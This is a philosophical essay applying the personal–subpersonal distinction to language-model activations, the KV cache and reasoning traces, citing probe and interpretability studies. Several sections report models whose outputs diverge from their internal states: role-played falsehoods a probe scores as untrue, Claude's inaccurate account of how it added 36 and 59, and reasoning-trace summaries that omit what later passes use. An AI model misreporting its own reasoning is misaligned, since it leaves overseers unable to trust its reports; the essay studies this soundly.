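# The personal–subpersonal distinction applied to forward passes and reasoning traces

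## The distinction, and what a language model does in one pass

The personal–subpersonal distinction separates two kinds of psychological description. Personal-level descriptions ascribe a belief, a decision or a pain to a whole individual, while subpersonal descriptions ascribe a state or a capacity to part of the individual, such as a brain region. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969, and philosophers of cognitive science have used and debated it ever since. The distinction has a new application in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because researchers can inspect the parts of these systems directly, and what they find does not always match the text the systems produce.

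In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. In character, such a model will assert falsehoods that people of the period believed, for instance that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. The researchers also applied a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the numbers inside the network whether a sentence is true. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false sentences and 1 the average score of true ones. Training the model to speak in character raised the score of the period falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43, still below the midpoint, while sentences true both then and now scored 0.86.

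Mismatches also occur without any role-play. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. Given one corrupted chain and one clean one, a probe scored the corrupted chain higher more than 98 percent of the time in all five set-ups. The models' stated confidence clustered at two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both. *Legible Failures* (2026) examines models that mix up which items in a prompt go together. On trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe picked the right answer from four candidates between 47 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

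The mock Darwin may disbelieve in the aether while affirming it, or the model as a whole may hold no such view and only some part of it may carry the information that the sentence is false. Goel and colleagues call their result "knowing but not saying", which credits the knowledge to the model. Sturgeon and colleagues more cautiously use "belief" as an operational shorthand. The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) explains why caution is needed: believing requires an internal state of the right kind, and carrying information is not enough. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age, but the tree has no beliefs.

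### Wholes and parts

In *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett distinguished a level of explanation that deals with people, what they feel and what they do, from a "sub-personal" one that deals with their brains and nerves. In his example of pain, a woman snatches her hand from a stove because it hurts, and she knows where it hurts. In a passage quoted in Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), Dennett holds that personal vocabulary cannot explain this any further, and that anyone who wants more must change the subject to nerves and brains.

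We often use the same psychological verb for a person and for a piece of brain tissue. We say that a man recognises his neighbour's face, and a neuroscientist reports that the fusiform gyrus, a strip of cortex on the underside of the brain, recognises faces. We say that a child prefers one song to another, and that a neuron "prefers" signals of a certain frequency.

Psychologists had begun to talk this way in earnest by the 1960s, and according to Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Dennett wanted to defend the practice. The psychologists used functional analysis, which breaks something a person can do into simpler capacities and assigns each one to a subsystem. For example, a person can add 47 and 38 in her head. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory, a "phonological loop" holds and rehearses speech-like sounds, a "visuospatial sketchpad" handles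 images and positions, and a "central executive" coordinates the two and sorts relevant information from irrelevant. The loop divides again into a store for sounds and a process that repeats them. Nothing in the loop can add, but the model explains how the person can by describing what the components do together.

Critics objected that this applies words to parts that make sense only for wholes, like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. They also complained that explaining an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents inside it never ends, since the smaller agents need explaining too. On Drayson's account, Dennett replied that the parts behave enough like people to justify the vocabulary, and that the regress stops so long as each team of subsystems is less clever than the agent it explains. At the lowest level, the parts are simple enough to describe without mental words.

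The remaining question is how the two kinds of account relate. Philosophers, following José Bermúdez, call this the interface problem. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, puts it in a form that all parties can accept, asking how the descriptions of everyday psychology relate to those of cognitive science. One answer is decomposition in the manner of Baddeley and Hitch. Jerry Fodor's answer was that having a belief consists in standing in a computational relation to an internal symbol, so that steps in a person's reasoning correspond to steps in the handling of symbols. Others look for the person's capacities directly in large patterns of neural activity. Some, including Hornsby, expect no scientific answer because they think the personal level is autonomous.

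*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) finds three different accounts in Dennett's book of how the personal and subpersonal levels relate. Dennett treats pain as belonging only to the personal level. He treats reasons differently: if someone acts for a reason, one of the information-processing events that cause the action must have the content of that reason. He replaces the ordinary word "awareness" with two technical terms, both of which apply to the whole system but have subpersonal criteria. Only the first requires a linguistic module to make the content available for report. Dennett was writing about people, but the choice between these accounts also matters for language models. Someone who extends his treatment of reasons to beliefs will look for the belief itself inside the network, while someone who extends his treatment of pain will think that is the wrong place to look.

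A related puzzle is what makes a state the individual's own. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, uses early vision to bring it out. The visual system works on the "assumption" that light comes from above, and so interprets an ambiguous shaded patch as a bump when it could equally be a dent lit from below. Most people also believe that light usually comes from above, but that belief does none of the work, and some illusions persist in people who know better. Here are two states with much the same content, and only one of them is the person's. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling which:

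- **Conscious awareness.** A state belongs to the individual if the individual is conscious of it.
- **Ability to report.** A state belongs to the individual if the individual can express it, or on stricter versions can also endorse it on reflection.
- **Integration into behaviour.** A state belongs to the individual if it guides what the individual does in a suitably connected way. A shopper who passes over the oranges when asked for green fruit believes that oranges are not green, even if the thought has never crossed her mind.

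Westfall's own proposal is that a state is personal if it is of a kind that everyday psychology recognises, such as a belief, mood or character trait. The tests may give different answers for the mock Darwin. A test of report favours the aether, since the model affirms it. To apply a test of integration, one would have to find out what else the probed state influences.

The distinction also depends on what "person" means. In a thick sense, a person is a rational, reflective agent whom others can hold responsible for what she does. Hornsby's persons are agents of this sort, and personal-level explanation in this sense seems not to apply to infants, other animals or machines. Most cognitive scientists use a thinner sense, in which a person is any individual cognitive system, and will ascribe personality traits to a rat. The thin sense is the useful one for language models, because it lets us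 ask whether a chatbot believes in the aether without first showing that it deserves blame for misleading anyone. "The whole system" is a less loaded name for whatever would hold the belief.

### One pass through the network

The whole system is harder to identify for a language model than for a woman at a stove. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model is, strictly speaking, a function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. It does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot. The "model" that plays Darwin is one of these larger systems. The parts, however, are known exactly. One run of the function is a forward pass, and nearly all current models compute it with an architecture called the transformer.

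The software begins by looking up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Goel and colleagues studied, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer adds two things to it. If $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ in the text after layer $\ell$, then

$$a_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}^{(\ell)}\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

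$$x_t^{(\ell)} = a_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FeedForward}^{(\ell)}\big(a_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Most models also rescale the vector before each step, which the formulas leave out. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so a late layer can still use what an early one contributed.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the running vector at each position, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. The result is the weighted sum of the values:

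$$\sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\!\big(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\big)}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and combines the results. The feed-forward step, by contrast, works on each position separately.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use the prompt "Michael Jordan plays" to illustrate what attention heads and feed-forward steps each do. An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward steps there combine the two names and add associated facts that the model learned in training, such as the link to basketball. Another head carries these facts to the position of "plays", where the model predicts the next word.

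After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a large matrix and so obtains one score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only "basketball", "baseball" and "golf", with scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The pass ends with these probabilities. A separate, simple program then draws one token according to the probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the text. The next pass runs on the longer text, and this repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

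A network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing a text. They vary with the text, while the weights, which are set in training, stay the same across conversations. A probe takes activations as its input. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, used the running vector at the last token of a sentence, taken after one chosen layer in the middle or later part of the network.

The probe's verdict and the model's assertion, which seem to conflict in the opening case, involve different amounts of computation. A single pass yields only probabilities for the next token, so no single pass asserts that the aether transmits light. The assertion takes a series of passes, with a token drawn after each, whereas the probe's verdict comes from one position at one layer. In the main experiment, the sentence under test was also in the user's turn, so the model was processing someone else's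 statement when the researchers took the reading, though they got much the same results with the sentence in the model's own turn.

### What is left when the pass ends

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a forward pass as a brief event that leaves only a single token behind. It discusses a finding by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who had their model, Claude, complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude wrote any of the second line, the network already contained a representation of "rabbit", the word that would end it. Šekrst writes that this representation is "gone once the pass ends". The philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly argues that almost nothing connects one pass with the next except the transcript.

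The text, now one token longer, carries over from one pass to the next, and so do the keys and values that each layer computed at each position. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token cannot change anything computed before it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that computing the earlier positions again is therefore wasteful. Instead, the software keeps the old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, and each new pass computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token alone. Much else is discarded, including the running vector, the queries, the intermediate results of the feed-forward steps and the probabilities of the tokens that were not drawn.

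Each pass leaves a lot of data in the cache. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the pass at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. By the same arithmetic, every token leaves 163,840 numbers in the cache, half of them in keys and half in values. The pass that first represented "rabbit" ends in a fraction of a second, but the keys and values derived from it remain, and on Beckmann and Butlin's account they steer the choice of each later word towards the rhyme. Most of the open models that researchers have since tested don't rely on a stored plan like this. They go back to the rhyme word of the first line throughout, using information that is also in the cache.

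Experiments show that the cache can affect a model's output even when the visible text stays the same. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports altering a model's internal computation just before it answered with a number. The first digit was still 1, but the keys and values stored at the preceding position changed in the upper layers. Copying the altered entries from just two layers into an unaltered run, with the visible text unchanged, reduced the log-probability margin in favour of completing the number as 17 from 0.39 to 0.10 nats, though the model still favoured 17.

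*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes a system that kept only the most recent keys and values in the cache. A model could sometimes still give a code from earlier in the prompt after the code's own entries had been discarded, so later entries must have contained enough information to answer. This evidence is behavioural, and does not show where in the cache the information was or that a model would reliably find it.

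The text and the weights together determine what the cache contains, so it would also be a mistake to treat the cache as a private memory. Given the same weights and the complete text, the software can delete the cache and rebuild it. Commercial services routinely do this when a conversation moves from one server to another, because rebuilding the cache takes fewer resources than sending it. Beckmann and Butlin note that the copy differs from the original only through tiny rounding errors, probably too small to alter anything like the plan for "rabbit". The cache therefore doesn't record whether the model sampled a given token itself or found it already in the text, unless the text reveals this. In the experiment with the number 17, the cache stopped matching the text only because researchers had interfered. Birch is right that the transcript, together with the weights, determines nearly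 everything, but the next pass also uses the cache.

### The reasoning trace

Before they answer, many current models produce text in which they work on the problem. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and is often hidden from the user or shown only in summary. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made long traces a standard feature around the turn of 2025. The model produces a trace one token at a time, by the same passes and draws as any other text, and each token joins the input for every later pass. Training has taught the model to write at length before answering, and markers in the text separate the trace from the answer.

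A reasoning trace lets a model return a result from its upper layers to its lowest. The cache can't do this, because the keys and values of layer 40 are available only to layer 40 of later passes and, through it, to the layers above. But once the program has drawn a token, that token enters the next pass at the bottom, and every layer can work on it. Without a trace, any chain of steps has to fit into one trip up through the layers. Sometimes it does, as when Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, used an internal representation of Texas to answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". A model with a trace can write "Dallas is in Texas" and start its next step from there.

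It does not follow that the answer depends on the trace, or that the trace is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what led to the answer. A model can have a sentence in its input and make little use of it. A trace can also contribute more than its words. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons in blocks, writes a short summary of each, and then can no longer attend to the block. The model computed the keys and values of each summary while it could still attend to the block. When the researchers discarded these and rebuilt them from the prompt and the summaries alone, results fell by 15 percentage points, although the text of the summaries was the same. Someone reading only the summaries would have missed something that the later passes were using. The full trace, including the hidden blocks, would have been enough to reconstruct it.

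## The case that activations are subpersonal

The probe in the mock Darwin experiment read a vector from partway through a forward pass. On one view, that vector is only information processing. Even if the system as a whole has beliefs, no activation is one of them. The arguments for this view come mostly from philosophers who were writing about people. These philosophers disagree about what a belief is, so their arguments can't simply be combined.

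### Beliefs as reasons

In Hornsby's example, a woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. If she had thought that another bus went there, she would have got on that one. Hornsby holds that this explanation is complete as it stands. It shows that what the woman did was reasonable, given what she thought and where she wanted to go. In a passage that Drayson quotes, John McDowell writes more generally that beliefs and desires belong in explanations that reveal things to be, or nearly to be, "as they rationally ought to be". A description of neurons firing, or of attention heads moving vectors, can show that one event was bound to follow another, but not that it was reasonable.

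Physicists can often explain the same thing in two ways. The gas laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and kinetic theory explains its behaviour by the motion of its molecules. Hornsby denies that we can explain the woman on the bus a second time in this way. Both accounts of the gas are impersonal, but a scientist who turns from the woman to her brain has stopped treating her as someone with reasons. Facts about mechanisms therefore cannot answer the questions we answer by citing beliefs.

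Hornsby's main argument concerns action. Descartes thought that the soul moves the hand through a gland in the brain. Hornsby asks whether the soul moves the hand directly. If it does, it has a magical power over something at a distance. If it works by moving the gland, it must know which movements of the gland have the right effect, and rational beings don't know that. She then puts the same question to physicalists who identify a woman's trying to move her hand with an event in her brain. The relevant bit of brain is also some way from the hand, and it has no knowledge of nerves. Hornsby concludes that Descartes went wrong by leaving out the person, and that the physicalists repeat his mistake. On her view, only a person can move her hand because she wants to, and the right answer to how she does it is that she just can.

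Physicalists can reply, as Hornsby anticipates, that they never said parts of the brain have the powers of agents. An event in the brain can cause a hand to move without knowing how, much as a falling branch can break a window. Hornsby's argument suggests that one cannot describe an action as an action without mentioning an agent. It is less clear that the agent's beliefs therefore cannot be states of her brain. Drayson points out that Donald Davidson agreed that explanation by reasons is autonomous but still held that each particular belief is identical with a state that science can describe. On a view like his, a vector could be a belief under one description and a list of numbers under another. Ruling this out requires the further claim, which Hornsby and McDowell make, that no belief is identical with a state of the mechanism.

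Neither Hornsby nor McDowell was discussing language models, so we have to infer what their view implies about chatbots. McDowell distinguishes what constitutes a fact about a person from what enables it. If a chatbot has beliefs, then an activation that tracks truth could at most help to enable them. But Hornsby would probably not grant that a chatbot has any. She writes that it is as if her word processor believed that she wants a capital letter after every full stop, but that of course it doesn't really believe anything. She takes persons to be rational, sentient animals. If a chatbot is more like the word processor than like such animals, it has no personal level for its activations to lie beneath.

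The view also seems to make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, irrelevant by definition to whether a model has beliefs. If no state of a mechanism could be a belief, then no probe can detect one, however well it works. Hornsby welcomes a similar consequence for people. On her view, beliefs do not have to show up in the workings of the brain, so neuroscientists cannot discover that we have none. This does little harm, because hardly anyone doubts that people have beliefs. But whether a language model has any is an open question, and the view excludes evidence that one would want to consider in answering it.

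Suppose we discovered that a chatbot worked by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, like the machine in Ned Block's thought experiment. Many people would stop crediting it with beliefs, though it would talk as well as before. A follower of Hornsby can reasonably agree, because a lookup table does not provide what enables belief. But this makes interpretability relevant again, since facts about the mechanism would help settle whether a system has beliefs, even if no part of the mechanism is itself a belief. Interpretationists, who ascribe whatever beliefs make best sense of a system's behaviour, also do not need to identify beliefs with activations, and they do not require the believer to be an animal.

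### Isolated states

Someone with no training in grammar can usually tell when a new sentence in her language is ungrammatical, but cannot say how she knows. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) supposes, as an example, that some of her internal states store the rules of the language. These states help to produce her belief that the sentence is ungrammatical, yet it would be odd to say that she believes the rules. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Unlike Hornsby, he thinks that beliefs are internal states too, so he proposes two marks of belief that subdoxastic states lack.

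One difference is that people have access to their beliefs. Someone who believes something will generally say so if asked, as long as she is attentive, cooperative and understands the question. She can also bring the belief to mind. Speakers can neither state the rules of their grammar nor bring them to mind. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by supposing that some mechanism blocks the access a person would otherwise have.

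The other mark is integration with the rest of what the person believes. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous," meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule is part of your grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule is part of your grammar, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But you won't draw that conclusion if your language system merely stores the rule, because the stored rule does little except help you understand speech and judge sentences.

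A language model doing arithmetic seems to offer a parallel. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million "features" that often respond to something a person can name, and traced which features led to the answer. They found two routes running at the same time. On one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

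The same features were active in the stand-in whether the researchers gave the sum in words or in bare symbols, so the model had not simply switched to the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process, as training shaped whatever circuits gave the right answer. Their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism, so they could have missed another route to 95.

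A model's false account of how it reached a sum is weak evidence that the states behind the answer fall short of belief. The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" look like subdoxastic states because they produce the answer but are missing from the model's account. But Stich's test of access is whether the subject will affirm what the state represents. A model that answers 95 could presumably also affirm that the sum ends in 5, and its explanation did include the fact that 6 and 9 make 15. Its mistake was about how it had reached the answer. People make this kind of mistake about states that are plainly beliefs. For example, a man may know that a colleague is unreliable and be wrong about whether that is why he voted against her.

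Another of Stich's examples is a closer match. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two copies of a photograph, one of them retouched to enlarge the woman's pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched copy but generally could not say what was different about it. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked. Stich would rather say that the question would have prompted a new belief, which the earlier state perhaps helped to form, than that the men had believed all along that the pupils were larger. Similarly, asking a model whether 36 plus 59 ends in 5 starts a new pass, so a yes does not show whether the feature in the earlier pass was already a belief.

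The evidence on integration from the addition case is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, which gives minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 to a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model can also use a result in a further step, as when it computed 9 as an intermediate result in working out that (4 + 5) × 3 is 27.

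This is a much wider range than Stich allows to a stored rule of grammar, though the feature does the same job in each case, supplying a digit to a calculation. A belief that the sum ends in 5 could also combine with an arbitrary conditional, such as "if the sum ends in 5, then the meeting is on Tuesday." These examples don't show whether the feature could do that too.

Stich writes only that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated and sets no threshold, so his criteria don't settle whether activations in general are subdoxastic, and two activations in the same pass may be classified differently. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a workspace of representations in Claude that the model can put into words. They report that once "France" is active in this workspace, the model can retrieve the country's capital,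 currency or continent. When they prevented the model from using the workspace, it still produced fluent, grammatical text but lost its more demanding abilities. Grammar in Claude may therefore be subdoxastic, much as Stich thought it was in people, while the contents of the workspace come closer to his description of belief.

A state could also have one of the two marks, access and integration, without the other. Stich had a hunch that it is no accident that they go together in people, but he did not know why they do. A post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers cases where they don't, and treats conscious access as the rival to integration. Using conscious access as the mark would leave the status of activations unsettled, since researchers can test what a model reports but have no agreed test of what, if anything, it is conscious of.

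Verbal states are not always well integrated either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that verbal and non-verbal states both meet standards such as Stich's imperfectly, and so are equally good candidates for belief. The addition case fits this quite well. The model's statement that it carried the 1 is clearly verbal, but it came after the answer and so had no part in producing it.

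Philosophers now often use "subpersonal" to mean what Stich meant by "subdoxastic". Drayson warns against this because, on Stich's picture, beliefs form an accessible and well-integrated subsystem of the mind, and a theory of the mind's parts describes them too. Showing that an activation is isolated therefore gives a reason to think it is not a belief, but other activations might be accessible and integrated enough to qualify. An argument that no activation is a belief needs a further premise, such as Hornsby's claim that beliefs are not states of a mechanism at all.

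### Inference by the parts

Language models play chess, write code and design exercise programmes, all of which seem to require inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) cautions against concluding that the models themselves infer. Seeing also requires inference, because the visual system has to settle on one interpretation of ambiguous light. But when a person sees a cup on a table, her early visual system does the inferring, and she just sees the cup. By the same reasoning, parts of a network may make inferences that the language model does not.

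This assumes that there can be inference without a believer who draws it, which Gilbert Harman denied. Harman thought that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can enter into inference, so he concluded that retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may well start there, but replies that it can relate states other than beliefs. He argues that if a retinal stimulation were a belief, we could not say what the person believed, because any sentence we tried would attribute to her a belief that she had no access to and could use for almost nothing.

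The comparison with vision shows that having a capacity doesn't prove that a system as a whole makes an inference, but the system may still make one. A person who adds in her head works out the sum herself, even though she relies on components that cannot add. The question is then whether a forward pass is more like seeing or more like mental arithmetic.

The visual system produces an appearance, and the person can then doubt it, walk round the object, or remember that the light in the room is misleading. If a language model is only the function that a forward pass computes, it does nothing further of this kind. Attributing inferences to the parts but not to the whole therefore requires a larger whole, such as a chatbot that keeps up a conversation over thousands of passes. A single pass might then relate to the conversation roughly as early vision relates to the rest of what a person does,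 and Claude's unwritten step from Dallas to Texas would be subpersonal.

The comparison with vision needs an explanation of why the visual system's inferences are not the seer's own. The natural explanation, which is Stich's, is that she cannot report their premises or use them for anything else. A model, by contrast, can readily state that Dallas is in Texas and use that fact for other purposes. The comparison therefore relies on activations being isolated in this way, and it is weakest for those that are least isolated.

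### Association without reasons

Gottlieb and colleagues also ask how a language model thinks, if it thinks at all. They approach the question through Stoljar and Zhang (2024), who argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think* that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT, if it thought, would not be. A rational thinker in this sense mostly makes correct inferences, meaning ones whose premises entail or support their conclusions. As Gottlieb and colleagues present the argument, ChatGPT's premises would always concern statistical patterns among words, so at best it would draw correct conclusions about words. Drawing conclusions about the world from those premises would be like inferring that Paris is a large city because "Paris" is a common word.

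Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, so that an irrational ChatGPT would be a thinker after all. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work does not decide that the pupil inferred nothing. Very different theories of inference agree on this:

- For Paul Boghossian, people who infer take their premises to support their conclusion, and they can be wrong about that.
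- For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind, and the rule may be a bad one.
- Cameron Buckner counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. A lioness may have learned that giraffes are safe to attack when they are stuck in sand. If she misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked, she has still made an inference.

The reply is convincing for occasional mistakes, but less convincing for the case Stoljar and Zhang describe, a supposed thinker whose premises never support its conclusions. The teacher can recognise the faulty step as an inference partly because the steps around it make sense. Their other premise, that ChatGPT would not be rational, is also disputable. *Are language models rational?* argues that norms of coherence do apply to at least some language models. The paper uses next-token probabilities to assign strengths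 to a model's beliefs, so it does not need to find a belief among the activations.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models are neither rational nor irrational, and that if the models think, they do so by association, as the thought of Paris may bring on the thought of France simply because the two are linked. To test for this, they ask what can change a transition from one mental state to another. A transition is probably associative if reasons cannot alter it directly and only conditioning can. In an example they take from Mandelbaum, someone eats lutefisk, a fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell makes her feel sick, even when she learns that poison on the fish was to blame. One form of conditioning is extinction, in which a dog that salivates at a bell stops doing so if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Another is counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite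 value to an association, as when a shock collar puts a dog off leaving the yard.

Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing what a language model does. They argue that further training on text is a form of extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it then trains on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the link will fade. They count fine-tuning with human ratings as counterconditioning, since low ratings for replies like "that's a stupid question" discourage the model from giving them. Engineers can also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. Gottlieb and colleagues set this aside because it does not act on any particular transition. They compare it to electrodes in the brain, which could disturb any kind of thinking.

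Conversation is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues. A user who points out that Baltimore is not in Texas seems to give the model a reason to stop calling it the capital of Texas. Models can also pick up a rule from the prompt. Shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning, but they deny that the model is responding to reasons, because acting for a reason requires believing it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, and the weights do not change during a conversation, so the model cannot have come to believe what the user told it. The prompt does redirect the model's attention, but on the account they consider, attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so we would need to know whether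 the model infers before we could tell whether its attention is open to such criticism.

Gottlieb and colleagues' treatment of conversation seems to carry over to reasoning traces, which they do not discuss. Like a conversation, a trace changes the model's context but not its weights. If the treatment does carry over, a model that wrote "but Baltimore is in Maryland" halfway through a trace and then changed its answer would not have changed its mind for a reason.

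The weak point is the assumption that a model needs new weights to believe something new. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs. A momentary judgement that Baltimore is not in Texas might need only new activations, and later passes can use the keys and values it leaves in the cache. People also act on things they will have forgotten by the evening. It seems to matter here whether the thinker is the underlying model or one of its many instances, though Gottlieb and colleagues hope it does not. The model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, while the instance's context grows with every message.

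It is also hard to see how any language model could pass the test, because any change to the weights counts as conditioning and nothing can change a belief without changing the weights. A model that followed every argument perfectly would get the same result as one that only formed associations.

Even if the test were sound, it would give only doubtful support to the view that activations are subpersonal. The step from "sleep" to "furiously" happens within a single forward pass. If this step is part of the model's own thinking, as Gottlieb and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument, then some activations are among the model's thoughts, although it does not reason with them. If it is only a step in the machinery, like the inferences of the visual system, then retraining can show only how the machinery changes, not how the model thinks.

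## The case that some activations are the system's beliefs

Representationalists reject Hornsby's claim that no belief is identical with a state of a mechanism. On their view, a woman who believes that the shop is shut has an internal state that represents the shop as shut and affects her thinking and behaviour as such a belief should. Her belief consists in having this state, which is part of the machinery of her mind. If this is right about people, some of a language model's activations could be beliefs too, though showing that any of them are takes further argument.

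### Beliefs in the machinery

Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* describes propositional attitudes as "relations that organisms bear to mental representations". Propositional attitudes are states, such as beliefs and desires, whose content a sentence can express. In Fodor's theory, a farmer who believes it will rain and a farmer who wants it to rain can have the same internal representation but stand in different computational relations to it. The belief leads one farmer to cover his hay, and the desire leads the other to check the forecast.

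The theory is attractive partly because it explains how beliefs can cause actions. If the thought that the bus goes to Westminster is a state of the woman's brain, it can help to move her legs. Hornsby would object that such a cause does not show that getting on the bus was reasonable. A follower of Fodor can reply that the symbols affect one another in ways that mirror reasoning, so a state with that content tends to cause the actions that the content gives her reason to take.

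In William Lycan's homuncular functionalism, the mind is like an organisation with departments. To have a belief is to have one or more departments in a certain state, and that state's role in the organisation makes it the belief it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists in general hold that a state counts as a thought or a desire because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. A state of a computer chip can therefore be a thought or a desire if it has the right role.

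Being in third gear is a fact about a whole car, but it consists in the state of one part, the gearbox. Fodor and Lycan think of belief in roughly this way, so for them a theory of the parts can describe a state that is also the whole system's belief. Strictly speaking, Fodor would count an activation only as a representation, and the belief would be the system's standing in the right relation to it. Calling the activation itself a belief is convenient, but finding a representation is not enough to show that the system believes what it represents.

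The word "subpersonal" can make the two descriptions seem incompatible because, as Drayson warns, it is ambiguous. She points out that Bermúdez uses it first for any state that a theory of the parts describes, and then only for states cut off from conscious reasoning. Because he calls Fodor's theory a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, he concludes that Fodor cannot explain how people evaluate their own thoughts. It would be a similar mistake to argue that activations must be isolated from a model's reasoning because they are states of its parts.

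Drayson writes in her encyclopedia entry *Personal/subpersonal distinction* that both theories identify personal-level mental states with subpersonal phenomena. In her earlier survey, she is more cautious about Fodor, who left open whether each belief is identical with a computational state or only depends on one. Either way, we would look for a model's beliefs in its computations.

### Active and stored attitudes

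Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this attitude dispositional because it is inactive but the person can call on it. An attitude is occurrent when it is active, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's weights would encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode its occurrent ones. The candidates for belief in a forward pass would then be momentary judgements.

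This helps counter Gottlieb and colleagues' assumption that a model cannot come to believe anything new while its weights stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), discuss a similar worry based on an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a believer ought to revise a belief when she meets strong evidence against it. Since nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do, a state that cannot change in response to evidence is not a belief. The facts stored in fixed weights cannot change in this way, but the activations can, because models adjust to examples and corrections in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that Helton's argument could leave models with occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones.

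Chalmers's mapping also has to account for information a model gets during a conversation. If a user mentions early on that her dog is called Biscuit, the keys and values from that sentence stay in the cache while the conversation turns to something else. The information is then inactive but available, like a dispositional belief, but it is held in stored activations rather than in the weights.

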